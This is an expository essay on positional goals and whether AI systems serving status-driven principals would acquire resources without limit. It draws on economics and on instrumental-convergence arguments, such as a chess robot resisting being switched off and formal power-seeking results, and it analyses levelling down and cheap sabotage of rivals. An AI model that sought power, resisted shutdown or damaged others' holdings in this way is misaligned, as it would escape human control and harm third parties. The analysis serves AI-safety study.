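# Positional goals and unbounded resource acquisition by AI systems and the people who direct them

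## What a positional goal is, and why it matters who directs an AI system

A positional goal is one whose achievement depends on how one's holdings or standing compare with those of others. Being the richest person in the world is a positional goal, and so is having the strongest army in a region. Economists have studied such goals for more than a century, mostly to explain why people in rich countries keep working and spending as if they still lacked something. The subject also comes up in AI safety because an AI system that can earn, invest and build on someone's behalf will pursue whatever kind of goal that person gives it.

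Suppose two people each direct a capable AI system. One asks for a comfortable life, with a good house, medical care, free time and some security for the children. The other asks to become the richest person alive. The first system can estimate what all this costs, acquire that much plus a reserve, and stop. The second can't calculate a target from its instructions alone, because the amount it needs depends on how much the richest other person has. That person's wealth changes, and it will change faster if they also have a capable AI system and the same ambition.

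Both systems may be perfectly obedient. The difference in how many resources they take comes from the people who instruct them, so making AI systems follow instructions faithfully does not remove the difference.

### The basic terms

The principal of an AI system is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it follows. An absolute goal is one whose achievement does not depend on what others have. Living comfortably is nearly an absolute goal, though the price of a good house depends on what other people bid for it. The reference group for a positional goal is the set of people or agents with whom the goal's holder compares itself. It includes everybody if the goal is to be the richest person alive, but for most people it is usually more like colleagues and neighbours.

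A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If *x* is the agent's own resources and *y* is those of its reference group, an absolute goal has a utility function of the form *u*(*x*). A positional goal needs *u*(*x*, *y*), and utility can fall when *y* rises even though the agent loses no resources.

Marginal utility is the utility added by one more unit of a resource. A goal is satiable if, beyond some finite amount of resources, more adds nothing or almost nothing. Suppose the person who wants comfort has the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), with *x* in millions of dollars. Utility is 0.5 at $1 million, 0.9 at $9 million, and 0.99 at $99 million. The next $900 million adds only 0.009. A goal can have falling marginal utility without being satiable. If *u*(*x*) = log *x*, each extra million adds less than the one before, but every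 doubling adds the same amount, so utility grows without limit.

Whether a goal is positional and whether it is satiable are separate matters. An AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible has an absolute goal with no stopping point. Someone who only wants to be first has a positional goal, but gains nothing from a bigger lead as long as their rivals make no progress. How far a positional goal can be satiated depends on whether it concerns rank, share, ratio or gap.

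Several agents' goals are jointly satisfiable if all the agents can fully achieve them at the same time. Two people can both be comfortable, but they can't both be the richest. *When Wanting the Best Is Bad*, a philosophy paper, uses the term "exclusionary desires" for desires whose satisfaction prevents anyone else from having the same thing. The wording of a desire can determine whether it is exclusionary. Everyone can do their best, but only one person can do *the* best by a single standard. An instruction to make a company as good as possible differs in the same way from an instruction to make it the best in its industry.

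### Keynes's two classes of needs

A standard source for the distinction is John Maynard Keynes's short essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Barring major wars and much population growth, humanity might by then have solved "the economic problem", meaning the struggle for subsistence. To answer the objection that people always want more, he divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them lifts them above others. He conceded that needs serving this "desire for superiority" may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

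He did not pursue this concession and turned to how people would use their leisure. He expected some to go on blindly pursuing wealth, but thought everyone else would no longer have to applaud them. That is reassuring only if the few who carry on can't do much harm to the rest, and it is less reassuring if they direct powerful AI systems.

*Keynes's Mistake*, the first chapter of Robert and Edward Skidelsky's *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), treats the dropped concession as an oversight. The Skidelskys guess that relative needs looked too minor to dwell on at a time when most household money went on food, shelter and heating. Income per head in the rich countries did rise about fourfold in the seventy years after 1930, but the working week had only fallen from roughly fifty hours to forty when they wrote, whereas Keynes had imagined fifteen. The Skidelskys also give reasons for this other than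 positional wants, among them that many workers' pay stagnated and that some people like their jobs, so the long hours are not clear evidence for positional wants.

Thorstein Veblen noticed the desire for superiority before Keynes did. In 1899 he described "conspicuous consumption", spending that advertises wealth. In 1949 James Duesenberry added comparison with others to the economic theory of saving. He argued that the share of income a household saves depends more on its place in the income distribution than on its income.

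### Hirsch's positional goods

The term "positional good" comes from the economist Fred Hirsch. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, he argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. He contrasted a material economy, in which rising productivity keeps adding to supply, with a positional economy, in which rising productivity can't do this.

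Hirsch never gave a precise definition. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs one from the examples, defining positional goods as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The limit may be physical, as with paintings by Old Masters. It may be psychological, as with status symbols, which people enjoy because few others have them. Or crowding may spoil the good, as when too many people start visiting a little-known holiday spot. The word "positional" fits because access to such goods depends on one's position in the distribution of something else, usually money. For example, if three attractive jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them, even if every applicant has become better qualified.

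Many economists now use "positional" more narrowly, for a good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. Positional goals match this narrower sense. A Vermeer painting is always a positional good by Hirsch's definition, but in the narrower sense it is one only if its owner enjoys it partly because others don't have one.

Most real goods are only partly positional. Education gives a jobseeker an edge over others. But Donald Hirsch's *Note Biografiche*, which revisits his father's ideas after twenty-five years, observes that wider education can make everyone more prosperous if a modern economy needs a broadly educated workforce. Computing power looks similar, because it does useful work for its owner however much others have, and also helps to decide who is ahead.

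Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game, in which every gain is somebody else's loss. As Tyssedal points out, this is strictly true only where supply is fixed, and a pleasant suburb, for example, can usually take a few more houses. Competition can also be worse than zero-sum, as when everybody studies longer to compete for the same posts and the applicants as a group end up worse off. This is a contest, a situation in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning and do not get those resources back.

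Whether people chase status more as they get richer is less clear than Hirsch thought. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, argues that there is no a priori reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. Average consumption can rise but average standing can't, so one would expect extra consumption to lose its appeal faster than extra status, but price effects may more than outweigh this. Roughly, when everyone has more to bid, the same few top places cost more, and some people will decide that they aren't worth it.

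### Status, wealth rank and power

Writers on relative standing often fail to separate status, wealth rank and power over others, which don't always go together in practice. Status is respect that other people grant, so nobody can simply seize it. It also comes on many scales, so a pianist and a chef can each be at the top of their own profession without competing with each other. Wealth rank is a place in the ordering of fortunes, and it has only one scale. The Skidelskys argue that published league tables such as the *Sunday Times* Rich List have detached the competition for money from the competition for goods. They quote H. L. Hunt, in his day one of the richest men in the world, for whom money was "just a way of keeping score". Power over others is the ability to make them do things or to stop them from doing things.

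People trade wealth, power and status against one another. A dictator who keeps the borders closed gives up wealth, including his own, to hold on to power. A billionaire who competes to give away the most money gives up a higher wealth ranking to gain status.

An AI system would pursue wealth rank, status and power differently, and the worry about limitless acquisition applies most to wealth rank and least to status. The system has to gather assets to put its principal at the top of the rich list. It might need very little to make the principal admired, and visible hoarding could well hurt that effort. Power is harder to classify because resources usually help, but so does weakening whoever might resist.

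### Wanting standing for itself or for what it brings

A final goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it wants because it serves another goal. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) applies this distinction to relative standing, separating the desire to be above others for its own sake from the desire for the benefits that a high position brings. He imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which technology has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. Many of the usual reasons for wanting a high position weaken there. For example, someone who wanted to be rich to get the best doctors has less reason to care about rank once everybody has excellent doctors, but someone who simply wants to be richer than everybody else has as much reason to care as before.

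Keynes made a similar distinction about money. He thought it sensible enough to love money as a means to the enjoyments of life, but he called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

One instrumental reason to want to be ahead is safety. A government may want a stronger army than its neighbour's only because it fears invasion, and a company may want to lead in AI because it distrusts what a rival would do with the lead. From outside, such a principal can be hard to tell from one that loves being first. But a credible guarantee that the rival will not attack would remove the frightened government's reason to stay ahead, while a ruler who enjoys being ahead would still want to be.

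Scarcity can also give someone with an absolute final goal a positional instrumental goal. A person who wants a particular house by the sea, and doesn't care what the neighbours own, still has to outbid everyone else who wants it. So principals may compete over relative wealth even if none of them values it for its own sake.

### How the question entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Positional goals came up there in discussions of "friendly AI", a hypothetical system that would give people what they value without changing what they value. One thought experiment compares a friendly AI that serves non-positional wants, which depend on a thing's own properties, with one that serves positional wants, which depend on its rank among things of the same kind. For example, an owner with positional wants might want the longest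 yacht, whatever its length. The first system's job is hard, but the second's is impossible because it can hardly raise one person's standing without lowering another's. Even giving everyone a Rolls-Royce would leave their relative standing unchanged.

One reply is that there are many scales of status, so an AI could help each person rise on the one they care about most. This is a fair answer for status if people care about different scales and can be content near the top of a small one, but it doesn't help with wealth rank. Another proposal is to fill the bottom places with robots. That works only for people who would accept robots into their reference group, and a person who wants to outrank other people presumably would not. A third proposal is to give everyone the *feeling* of being respected, but then the system would be replacing what people value with something easier to supply, which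 it was supposed to avoid.

The impossibility is also narrower than it may look. It concerns an AI that has to satisfy everybody, so it is a result about joint satisfiability. An AI system with a single principal faces no such obstacle, since one person can perfectly well be the richest alive. Whether that person would then have enough is a different question, and the thought experiment leaves it open. The fear that positional goals lead to unlimited acquisition depends on the answer, and it rests on an argument in three steps:

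1. Powerful agents, whether the people who direct AI systems or AI systems themselves, hold positional goals.
2. No amount of resources satisfies a positional goal.
3. Therefore these agents will acquire resources without limit.

Even if the first two steps are true, the third holds only if acquiring resources is the best way to get ahead. An agent can also improve its relative standing by reducing what others have (levelling down). An agent that did this might acquire little and still do a lot of harm.

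## Rank, share, ratio and gap: which relative goals can be satisfied

The second step of that argument, that no amount of resources satisfies a positional goal, is true of some positional goals but not others. Whether it is true depends on what an agent A with holdings *x* means by wanting to do well relative to a rival B with holdings *y*. Five simple utility functions cover most of the possibilities.

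| Goal | A's utility | Highest possible value | Can A reach it? | Effect of doubling both holdings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 1 if *x* > *y*, otherwise 0 | 1 | Yes, with any lead | None |
| Share | *x*/(*x* + *y*) | 1 | Only if B has nothing | None |
| Ratio | *x*/*y* | No maximum | No | None |
| Gap | *x* − *y* | No maximum | No | The gap doubles |
| Not being behind | −(*y* − *x*) if *x* < *y*, otherwise 0 | 0 | Yes, by drawing level | Any shortfall doubles |

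Rank goals are easy to satisfy. In *Priority and Position*, Freiman (2014) retells a story about the soprano Maria Callas, who demanded that any opera house where she sang pay her one dollar more than its next-highest-paid singer. If the next singer got $500, $501 was enough, and $5,000 would have met this demand no better. The required sum depends on the other singer's fee, but for any given fee it is finite and the opera house can calculate it.

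A's share can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when B has nothing, but A can get close while B still has money. If B has a fixed $1 million and A has *x* million, A's share is *x*/(*x* + 1). This is the same function as for the person who wanted a comfortable life, and it levels off in the same way. So a share goal is satiable if the rival's wealth stays fixed, although the amount A needs is proportional to that wealth. To reach a share of 0.99, A needs $99 million against a rival with $1 million and $99 billion against one with $1 billion.

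That calculation assumes A can acquire resources without taking them from B. If everything already belongs to somebody and the total is *T*, A's share is *x*/*T*. Marginal utility then no longer falls, because each extra unit adds the same 1/*T* until A owns everything. An agent with a share goal might look nearly content while there are unclaimed resources to gather, and then turn out to want everything once there are none.

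Ratio and share goals put outcomes in the same order, because the share equals *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the ratio. An agent choosing between guaranteed outcomes would therefore choose the same thing under either goal, but its choices about gambles can differ. Suppose A has 60, B has 40, and A can take a bet with even chances of losing everything or rising to 160. The bet raises A's expected ratio from 1.5 to 2 and lowers its expected share from 0.6 to 0.4, so A accepts with a ratio goal and declines with a share goal. Because ratios have no ceiling, a large enough prize will always justify such a bet under a ratio goal.

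Gap goals are the plainest case of insatiability. Each extra unit adds one unit of utility, however far ahead A already is.

The points above apply to agents that want as high a ratio or gap as possible. If A only wants *at least* twice as much as B, then 80 is enough when B has 40, and the goal is satiable. Any unbounded relative goal becomes satiable if the agent sets a target level and doesn't care about exceeding it.

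With more than one rival, the meaning of *y* also depends on the goal. To be first, A only has to beat the strongest rival, so *y* is what that rival has. For a share goal, *y* is what everyone else has put together. In a group of a thousand people where one has 10 units and the others have 9 each, the one with 10 is the richest but owns about 0.1% of the total and would need 8,991 units to own half.

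### Gaining more or leaving the rival with less

Now let A have 60 and B have 40, and compare three changes. Both holdings double, or A gains 40, or B loses 20.

| Goal | Start (60, 40) | Both double (120, 80) | A gains 40 (100, 40) | B loses 20 (60, 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
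| Not being behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A wants only to be first, or not to be behind, none of these changes is worth the effort. With a gap goal, A does best by gaining 40. With a share goal, A does best when B loses 20, which raises A's share to 0.75 even though A gains nothing and the total falls from 100 to 80. To reach the same share by acquisition, A would have to go from 60 to 120. Levelling down can therefore be attractive, because it serves A's share goal as well as a large acquisition would and may take much less effort.

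With a share goal, the appeal of reducing a rival's holdings depends on who is ahead. If A holds *x* and B holds *y*, an extra unit for A raises A's share at the rate *y*/(*x* + *y*)², and removing a unit from B raises it at the rate *x*/(*x* + *y*)², which is *x*/*y* times as fast. At 60 to 40, removing a unit from B is worth 1.5 units gained to A, and at 90 to 10 it is worth nine. For B, at 60 to 40, removing a unit from A is worth only two thirds of a unit gained. The leader therefore has the stronger reason to drag the other down, although people tend to associate that wish with the envy of those at the bottom. With a gap goal, removing a unit from the rival is always worth one unit gained, whoever is ahead.

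Seizing B's resources is better still for A, if A can manage it. Moving 20 from B to A leaves A with 80 and B with 20, so A's share is 0.80 and the gap is 60. A is more likely to destroy what it can't use, such as B's reputation or the loyalty of B's staff.

Whether general growth satisfies the leader depends on which relative goal the leader has. Freiman points out that doubling everyone's votes gives no more power to those who have fewer, and that moving every runner's starting gate forward by the same distance doesn't help the runners at the back. Voting power depends on shares, while a runner's head start depends on gaps. If A has 60 and B has 40, giving each of them 40 more leaves A's gap at 20 but lowers A's share from 0.60 to 0.56. If A's goal is to maintain that share, A would turn down the gift even though it would make both of them richer.

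### Levelling down in the philosophical literature

Philosophers mostly use "levelling down" in a narrower sense, for reducing what the better-off have so that they come closer to the worse-off. This is a standard problem for egalitarians because it seems to make some people worse off and nobody better off. *More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse 2004) summarises a reply that Harry Brighouse developed with Adam Swift. They published it in 2006, and it has shaped most later philosophical work on the subject. They define positional goods as goods whose absolute value to their possessors depends on the possessors' place in the distribution. Taking some of a positional good from the people at the top can therefore make the people below absolutely better off in some respect. For example, a bachelor's degree is more useful to a jobseeker when fewer rivals have doctorates. So even someone who cares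 only about how the worst-off fare, and not about equality, has a reason to level down.

Tyssedal thinks the argument fails, and returns to the three attractive jobs that go to the best-qualified applicants. If the differences in education shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers have to choose in some other way, and the people who used to come last may not do any better. Econlib, an online economics library, has a similar example about Picassos. As long as the top hundred bidders can buy the hundred most wanted paintings, it makes no difference to the bidder in 101st place how narrowly he misses out.

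Both examples are about rank. *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (Harel Ben-Shahar, 2018) separates ordinal positional goods from cardinal ones. On the natural reading of those words, only order matters for an ordinal good, while the size of the difference also matters for a cardinal one. Tyssedal's objection is right about ordinal goods but doesn't apply to cardinal ones. In a lawsuit, one of Brighouse and Swift's own examples, an opponent with a slightly better lawyer is less of a threat than one with a vastly better lawyer, so cutting the stronger side's budget probably helps the weaker side even if that side remains weaker.

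An ambitious principal with a rank goal gains from damaging a rival only if the damage changes who is ahead, while one with a share, ratio or gap goal gains from any amount of damage.

### When everyone has the same goal

So far, only A has had a relative goal. If two singers at the same opera house had Callas's clause in their contracts, no pair of fees would satisfy both contracts.

Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) make this point more generally in *Contests for Status*. They suppose that an organisation sorts its members into status classes, and define each member's status as the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. The total is zero however the organisation draws the classes, because every pair of members contributes zero to it. If two members are in different classes, the pair adds one to the higher member's status and subtracts one from the lower member's.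 If they are in the same class, it changes neither. For example, three people in separate classes have statuses of 2, 0 and −2. If the organisation promotes the middle one to the top class, their statuses become 1, 1 and −2.

In *Allocating Positional Goods*, Xiao (2026) reaches a similar result in mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for allocating things among people whose preferences are private. In Xiao's model, a company sells a status good in different tiers. A customer's status is the fraction of customers in lower tiers plus half the fraction in the same tier, so if everyone takes part, the average is always one half. The company can't sell high status to everyone, because the top tier gives less status as more customers join it. If 10% of customers are in the top tier, their status is 0.95 and the other 90% average 0.45. If half are in the top tier, their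 status falls to 0.75, and if everyone is, it falls to 0.5.

Even when the total amount of status is fixed, some allocations are better than others, because people value status differently and all of them pay for it. Xiao considers a company that serves everyone and can't pay subsidies, and finds that customers do best on average in a single shared tier if few of them value status enormously, because competing for higher tiers costs them more than it is worth. If there is a long tail of people who care a great deal, separate tiers are better on average, though those who care least still lose.

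The constant total also depends on counting a tie as half a win. If a tie counts as a failure, as in the rank goal in the first table, the goal is "I want to be first". At most one agent can achieve it, and agents tied for first all fail. If a tie counts as a success, the goal becomes "I don't want anyone to be ahead of me", and everyone can achieve it at once by being equal.

For the other forms, whether both agents can be satisfied depends on how much each would settle for. The shares of A and B add up to 1, so two agents who each insist on 60% can't both have it, but both can be satisfied if one of them would settle for 40%. The two agents' gaps add up to zero, so they can't both be positive, and their ratios multiply to 1, so they can't both be above 1.

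Status can be an exception to these limits because people can be ranked on many scales. Freiman adds, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, that people can also weight those scales differently. Suppose Ann scores 9 for music and 3 for money, and Ben scores 3 for music and 9 for money. If Ann weights music at 80% and money at 20%, she beats Ben by 7.8 to 4.2. If Ben reverses the weights, he beats Ann by the same margin, so each ranks first by their own weighting.

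### Not wanting to be behind

The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a well-known model of people who dislike inequality between themselves and others. For two people, A's utility is

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The number α measures how much A minds being behind, and β how much A minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), and that 0 ≤ β < 1. Both losses are zero when A and B are equal, so everyone can avoid them at the same time, though among many people a single inequality leaves somebody behind.

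Only the comparative part of the goal has a point at which A has enough. The whole goal can never be fully satisfied because of the first term. When A is level with B or ahead, A still gains 1 − β from each extra dollar, which is always positive.

People like this can be quite destructive when they are behind. Suppose A has 60, B has 40, and α is 4. B's utility is 40 − 4 × 20 = −40. If both holdings double, B's utility falls to −80, so B is worse off with 80 than with 40. If both end up with 30, B's utility is 30, so B would gladly give up 10 to see A lose 30. In general, someone who is behind will give up a dollar if it costs the other person at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $1.25 when α is 4. Fehr and Schmidt think at least some people have an α as high as 4.

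One piece of evidence is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, but responders often reject low offers, and most proposers offer 40% to 50%. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with an α of 4 rejects anything below about 44%. But some of what looks like a dislike of being behind is a wish to punish meanness. In an experiment by Blount that Fehr and Schmidt cite, responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the split than when a random device had.

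Fehr and Schmidt say that people who enjoy being ahead, for whom β is negative, "clearly exist", but leave them out because they make almost no difference to the outcomes of the games in the paper. When such a person is ahead, the formula becomes *x* plus some multiple of the gap, and neither part has a maximum.

These people might also attack someone who is already below them. In a footnote, Fehr and Schmidt work out when this would happen in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In a group of four, if it costs 50 cents to destroy a dollar, a player who contributed nothing attacks a contributor only if β is −3 or lower, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. If it costs 20 cents, a β of −0.75 is enough. So people with a fairly mild taste for being ahead can become destructive if destruction is cheap, and capable AI systems could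 well make some kinds of sabotage cheaper.

### The choice of reference group

A wish to be first can be modest or endless, depending on whom the agent counts as a rival. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players in a laboratory game compare themselves with all the other players, but note that this assumption won't always hold elsewhere. They cite a study by Bewley in which workers at non-unionised firms compared their pay only with that of others within their firm, whereas unions compare pay across firms and even sectors. Changing the reference group changes *y*, even if nobody's holdings change.

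With live rivals, *y* can change while A is working towards it, and may change because A is working towards it. Someone who wants to be richer than John D. Rockefeller ever was is aiming at a past record, which is fixed, so once they pass it nobody else can undo the achievement. That goal is effectively absolute. But a fixed record doesn't make it possible to satisfy a goal of maximizing the ratio or gap, because both keep rising with *x* when *y* is constant, so a person who wants to beat Rockefeller by as much as possible never finishes.

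A rank goal is much harder to satisfy when the rivals include people who don't exist yet. To be the richest person who will *ever* live, A has to beat people whose fortunes nobody can estimate. More wealth always improves A's chances a little, and so does preventing anyone else from getting rich later. The goal can be even harder to satisfy when the rivals are hypothetical. If A wants to do at least as well as anybody could have done in A's place, A needs the largest achievable fortune, so pursuing the rank goal means maximising wealth.

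At the other extreme, A might hold everything, so that *y* is zero. A is then first, is not behind, and has a share of 1, which fully satisfies any of these goals. The ratio is undefined because it involves dividing by zero. The gap is *x*, so an agent with a gap goal would now behave exactly like one that wants as many resources as possible for their own sake, and would keep acquiring them long after it had no competition.

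Having rivals with nothing is also different from having no rivals. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for larger groups divides the comparison terms by the number of other people, so it is undefined for an agent that is alone. Anyone writing a relative objective for an AI system would need to settle that case explicitly and decide whether an agent with no competitors counts as first. If it does, the agent could win by removing its competitors.

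### Goals that are positional only in part

Most goods are only partly positional, so few real goals are as pure as those in the first table. Freiman explains that Brighouse and Swift distinguish three ways a good can be positional. Education is openly competitive, because people know they are using it to compete for jobs. Health is competitive in a less obvious way, since a healthier worker can outwork a sicker one. Wealth can be positional without any competition, if having much less than others damages a person's self-respect or shuts them out of social life.

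Goods also vary a lot in how positional they are. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, a survey of a representative sample in Sweden, found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety might not be positional at all.

A simple way to write a mixed goal is *x* − γ*y*, where γ runs from 0 for a purely absolute goal to 1 for a gap goal. Let γ be 0.5 in the example where A has 60 and B has 40. A's utility starts at 40. It rises to 80 if both double, also to 80 if A gains 40, and only to 50 if B loses 20. Compared with a gap goal, A has much less reason to hurt B and more reason to want both to grow. But A never has enough, because its utility keeps rising with *x*. A mixed goal can be satisfied only if both of its parts can. Someone who wants a comfortable life and also to be the richest person in town has such a goal, and it may not take much to satisfy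 it.

Some positional wants would also disappear if circumstances changed. In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, Cass (2023) calls a good "position-sensitive" if its value happens to depend on relative position, and "position-defined" if it consists in having a certain position. A degree is position-sensitive because it gets people better jobs only when employers choose by qualifications. That advantage would weaken if there were more good jobs or if employers stopped rewarding qualifications the work doesn't need. First place in a race is position-defined, and neither growth nor a change in the rules can give it to more people.

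Whether a person's goal is insatiable can depend on wording they may never have thought about. "Make me the richest person alive" is a rank goal, and "don't let us fall behind" is a goal of not being behind. Both have a finite target at any given moment, though meeting it once doesn't guarantee meeting it later. "Get us as far ahead as you can" describes a gap or a ratio, and that goal is insatiable. "Get us as much of the market as possible" is a share goal, which has a ceiling, but the company reaches it only when nobody else has any of the market. An AI system told only to "put us ahead" would have to guess which of these its principal meant, and under some of those guesses it could stop once the principal led by a dollar.

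## Why a goal that can be met may still call for more resources

An AI system that stopped once its principal led by a dollar would have to know that the principal was ahead and that nobody would catch up. It can rarely be certain of either. Rivals hide some of what they own, and a lead that looks safe today may be gone next year. So although a rank goal has a highest possible value, an agent can usually use more resources to make success more likely.

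Economists usually model choices of this kind with expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If being first is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, expected utility is the probability of being first, which can approach 1 without reaching it. Beyond some point more resources add almost nothing, so the goal still counts as satiable, but if resources are easy to get, even that small gain may be enough for an agent to keep acquiring them.

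### The instrumental convergence argument

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so if it is sufficiently capable and cares only about chess, it will try to stay on. Omohundro also expected it to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. He said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

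Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* extends the argument from unbounded goals, such as a robot's goal of winning as many games as possible, to goals that look self-limiting. The example in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, is an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten. It could count them again, build better sensors, and then build computers to work out whether the sensors or its own memory might be faulty. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent has no other use for its resources.

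The same guide quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right, but the paperclip agent has a reason to seek resources even though it doesn't want to dominate anyone, because resources help it make paperclips. Pinker's point also offers little reassurance about rank goals, since a person with the alpha-male psychology can give an AI system the goal it would otherwise lack.

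Once an agent has made ten paperclips, it can count them and be almost certain that it has met its goal. Staying first is harder because whether a leader is still first next year depends on what rivals do in the meantime, so the leader needs a reserve against things it can't foresee.

### What more certainty costs

Suppose a leader with *R* units of resources has a probability *R*/(*R* + 1) of staying first. With 9 units the probability is 90%, with 99 it is 99%, and with 999 it is 99.9%. Each additional unit raises the probability, so the leader never stops acquiring them if doing so has no downside.

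Now suppose success is worth 1 and each unit costs 0.0001. The *n*th unit raises the probability by 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The 99th unit adds 1/9,900, or about 0.000101, slightly more than it costs, while the 100th adds 1/10,100, or about 0.000099, slightly less. The leader therefore stops at 99 units and accepts a 1% chance of losing the lead.

In general, if success is worth *V* and each unit costs *c*, the leader stops at about √(*V*/*c*) − 1 units. It therefore holds about ten times as many units if resources become a hundred times cheaper or if success becomes a hundred times more valuable.

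The result also depends on how quickly extra resources reduce the risk. In the table, success is worth 1, and the last column shows a leader for whom each unit halves the remaining risk.

| Cost per unit | Leader stops at, if the chance is *R*/(*R* + 1) | Leader stops at, if each unit halves the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 13 |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 19 |
| 0.00000001 | 9,999 | 26 |
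| 0 | Never | Never |

The *R*/(*R* + 1) curve suits a leader who has no idea how large a threat might be. It implies a one in 1,000 chance of a threat too big for 999 units to handle. The halving curve suits threats that are very rarely large, or precautions like independent backups, where each new copy removes much of the remaining danger. A leader who uses the halving curve barely reacts to falling prices. So whether a leader will hoard enormous amounts when resources are cheap depends a good deal on whether that leader thinks enormous threats are plausible.

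An instruction to stay first also calls for far more resources than an instruction to be first at the end of this year. Suppose *R*/(*R* + 1) is the chance of staying first for one year, and each year is independent of the others. A leader with 99 units then has a 99% chance of staying first for one year, but only about a 61% chance of staying first for fifty years running. To raise the fifty-year chance to 99%, it would need about 5,000 units.

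Unlimited acquisition therefore requires that getting more resources take almost no effort, carry almost no risk and involve giving up almost nothing else the agent values. Machines that build copies of themselves might bring the effort close to zero. Anyone who wants more than one thing also has to consider what they would give up. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that cares only about being first has no such reasons to hold back.

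Even that agent has to consider risk. Suppose the units are free, but each one carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking rivals or regulators into taking the lead away. The probability of staying first is then *R*/(*R* + 1) × 0.9999^*R*, which is highest at 99 or 100 units. The agent has no scruples and no other wants, but it stops there because the risk from another unit would outweigh the protection it adds. It would have no reason to stop there if it became too strong for anyone to take anything from it.

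### When a rank goal favours a gamble

An agent that is behind may prefer a gamble to steady accumulation. Suppose A has 100, B has 150, and A can toss a fair coin that leaves A with either 0 or 200. On average, A gains nothing from the toss. But if A wants only to be first, the toss raises its expected utility from 0 to 0.5.

Other relative goals don't have this effect. With a ratio or gap goal, A is indifferent to the toss. With a share goal, A declines it because its expected share would fall from 0.40 to 0.29. A also declines if it cares only about how far behind it is, since its expected shortfall would rise from 50 to 75.

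A can improve on the coin toss with another fair bet. It needs only slightly more than 150, so it would do better with a bet that leaves it with just over 150 with a probability just under two thirds, and with nothing otherwise. No fair bet can give A a two-thirds chance of coming first, because its average holdings would then exceed 100. A would also accept bad odds. It would prefer a 10% chance of ending up with 151 and a 90% chance of ending up with nothing to certain second place, even though it loses about 85 units on average by taking that bet.

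B has the opposite attitude, since it is already first and any gamble on its own holdings can only hurt. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents with randomly selected desires tend to favour choices that leave less to chance. This pattern fits a leader with a rank goal but not a runner-up with the same goal. The runner-up's gambling also gives the leader a reason to acquire more. B's lead of 50 is safe if A stands still, but if A tosses the coin, B has only an even chance of staying first. B would need more than 200 to be safe from that toss, and still more if A could find a bet with a larger prize.

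In a 1992 paper, the economist Arthur Robson modelled people who care about both their wealth and their rank in the distribution of wealth. The concern for rank can make them accept fair gambles that they would refuse if they cared only about wealth. Suppose someone with $100,000 can win or lose $50,000 on a coin toss. Five neighbours have between $50,000 and $100,000, and forty have between $100,000 and $150,000. Winning would move this person past forty people, while losing would put them behind only five more. If rank matters enough to them, they will toss the coin despite disliking the risk to their money.

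A rank goal can therefore be dangerous even if no one hoards resources. Someone who directs a powerful AI system and has fallen behind may be willing to risk a great deal on a plan that will probably fail, and other people may bear much of the loss if it does.

### What the formal results on power-seeking prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the instrumental convergence argument into theorems. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state is, roughly, the best total reward the agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible ways of assigning rewards. They prove that if the futures open to the agent from state A include a copy of those open from state B, with only the names of the states changed, then A has at least as much power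 as B under most assignments of rewards.

A small example shows what "most" means. An agent can either shut down for good, or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two corners. In four of them a corner gets the 3, so the best policy is to enter the room. In the other two, the best policy is to shut down.

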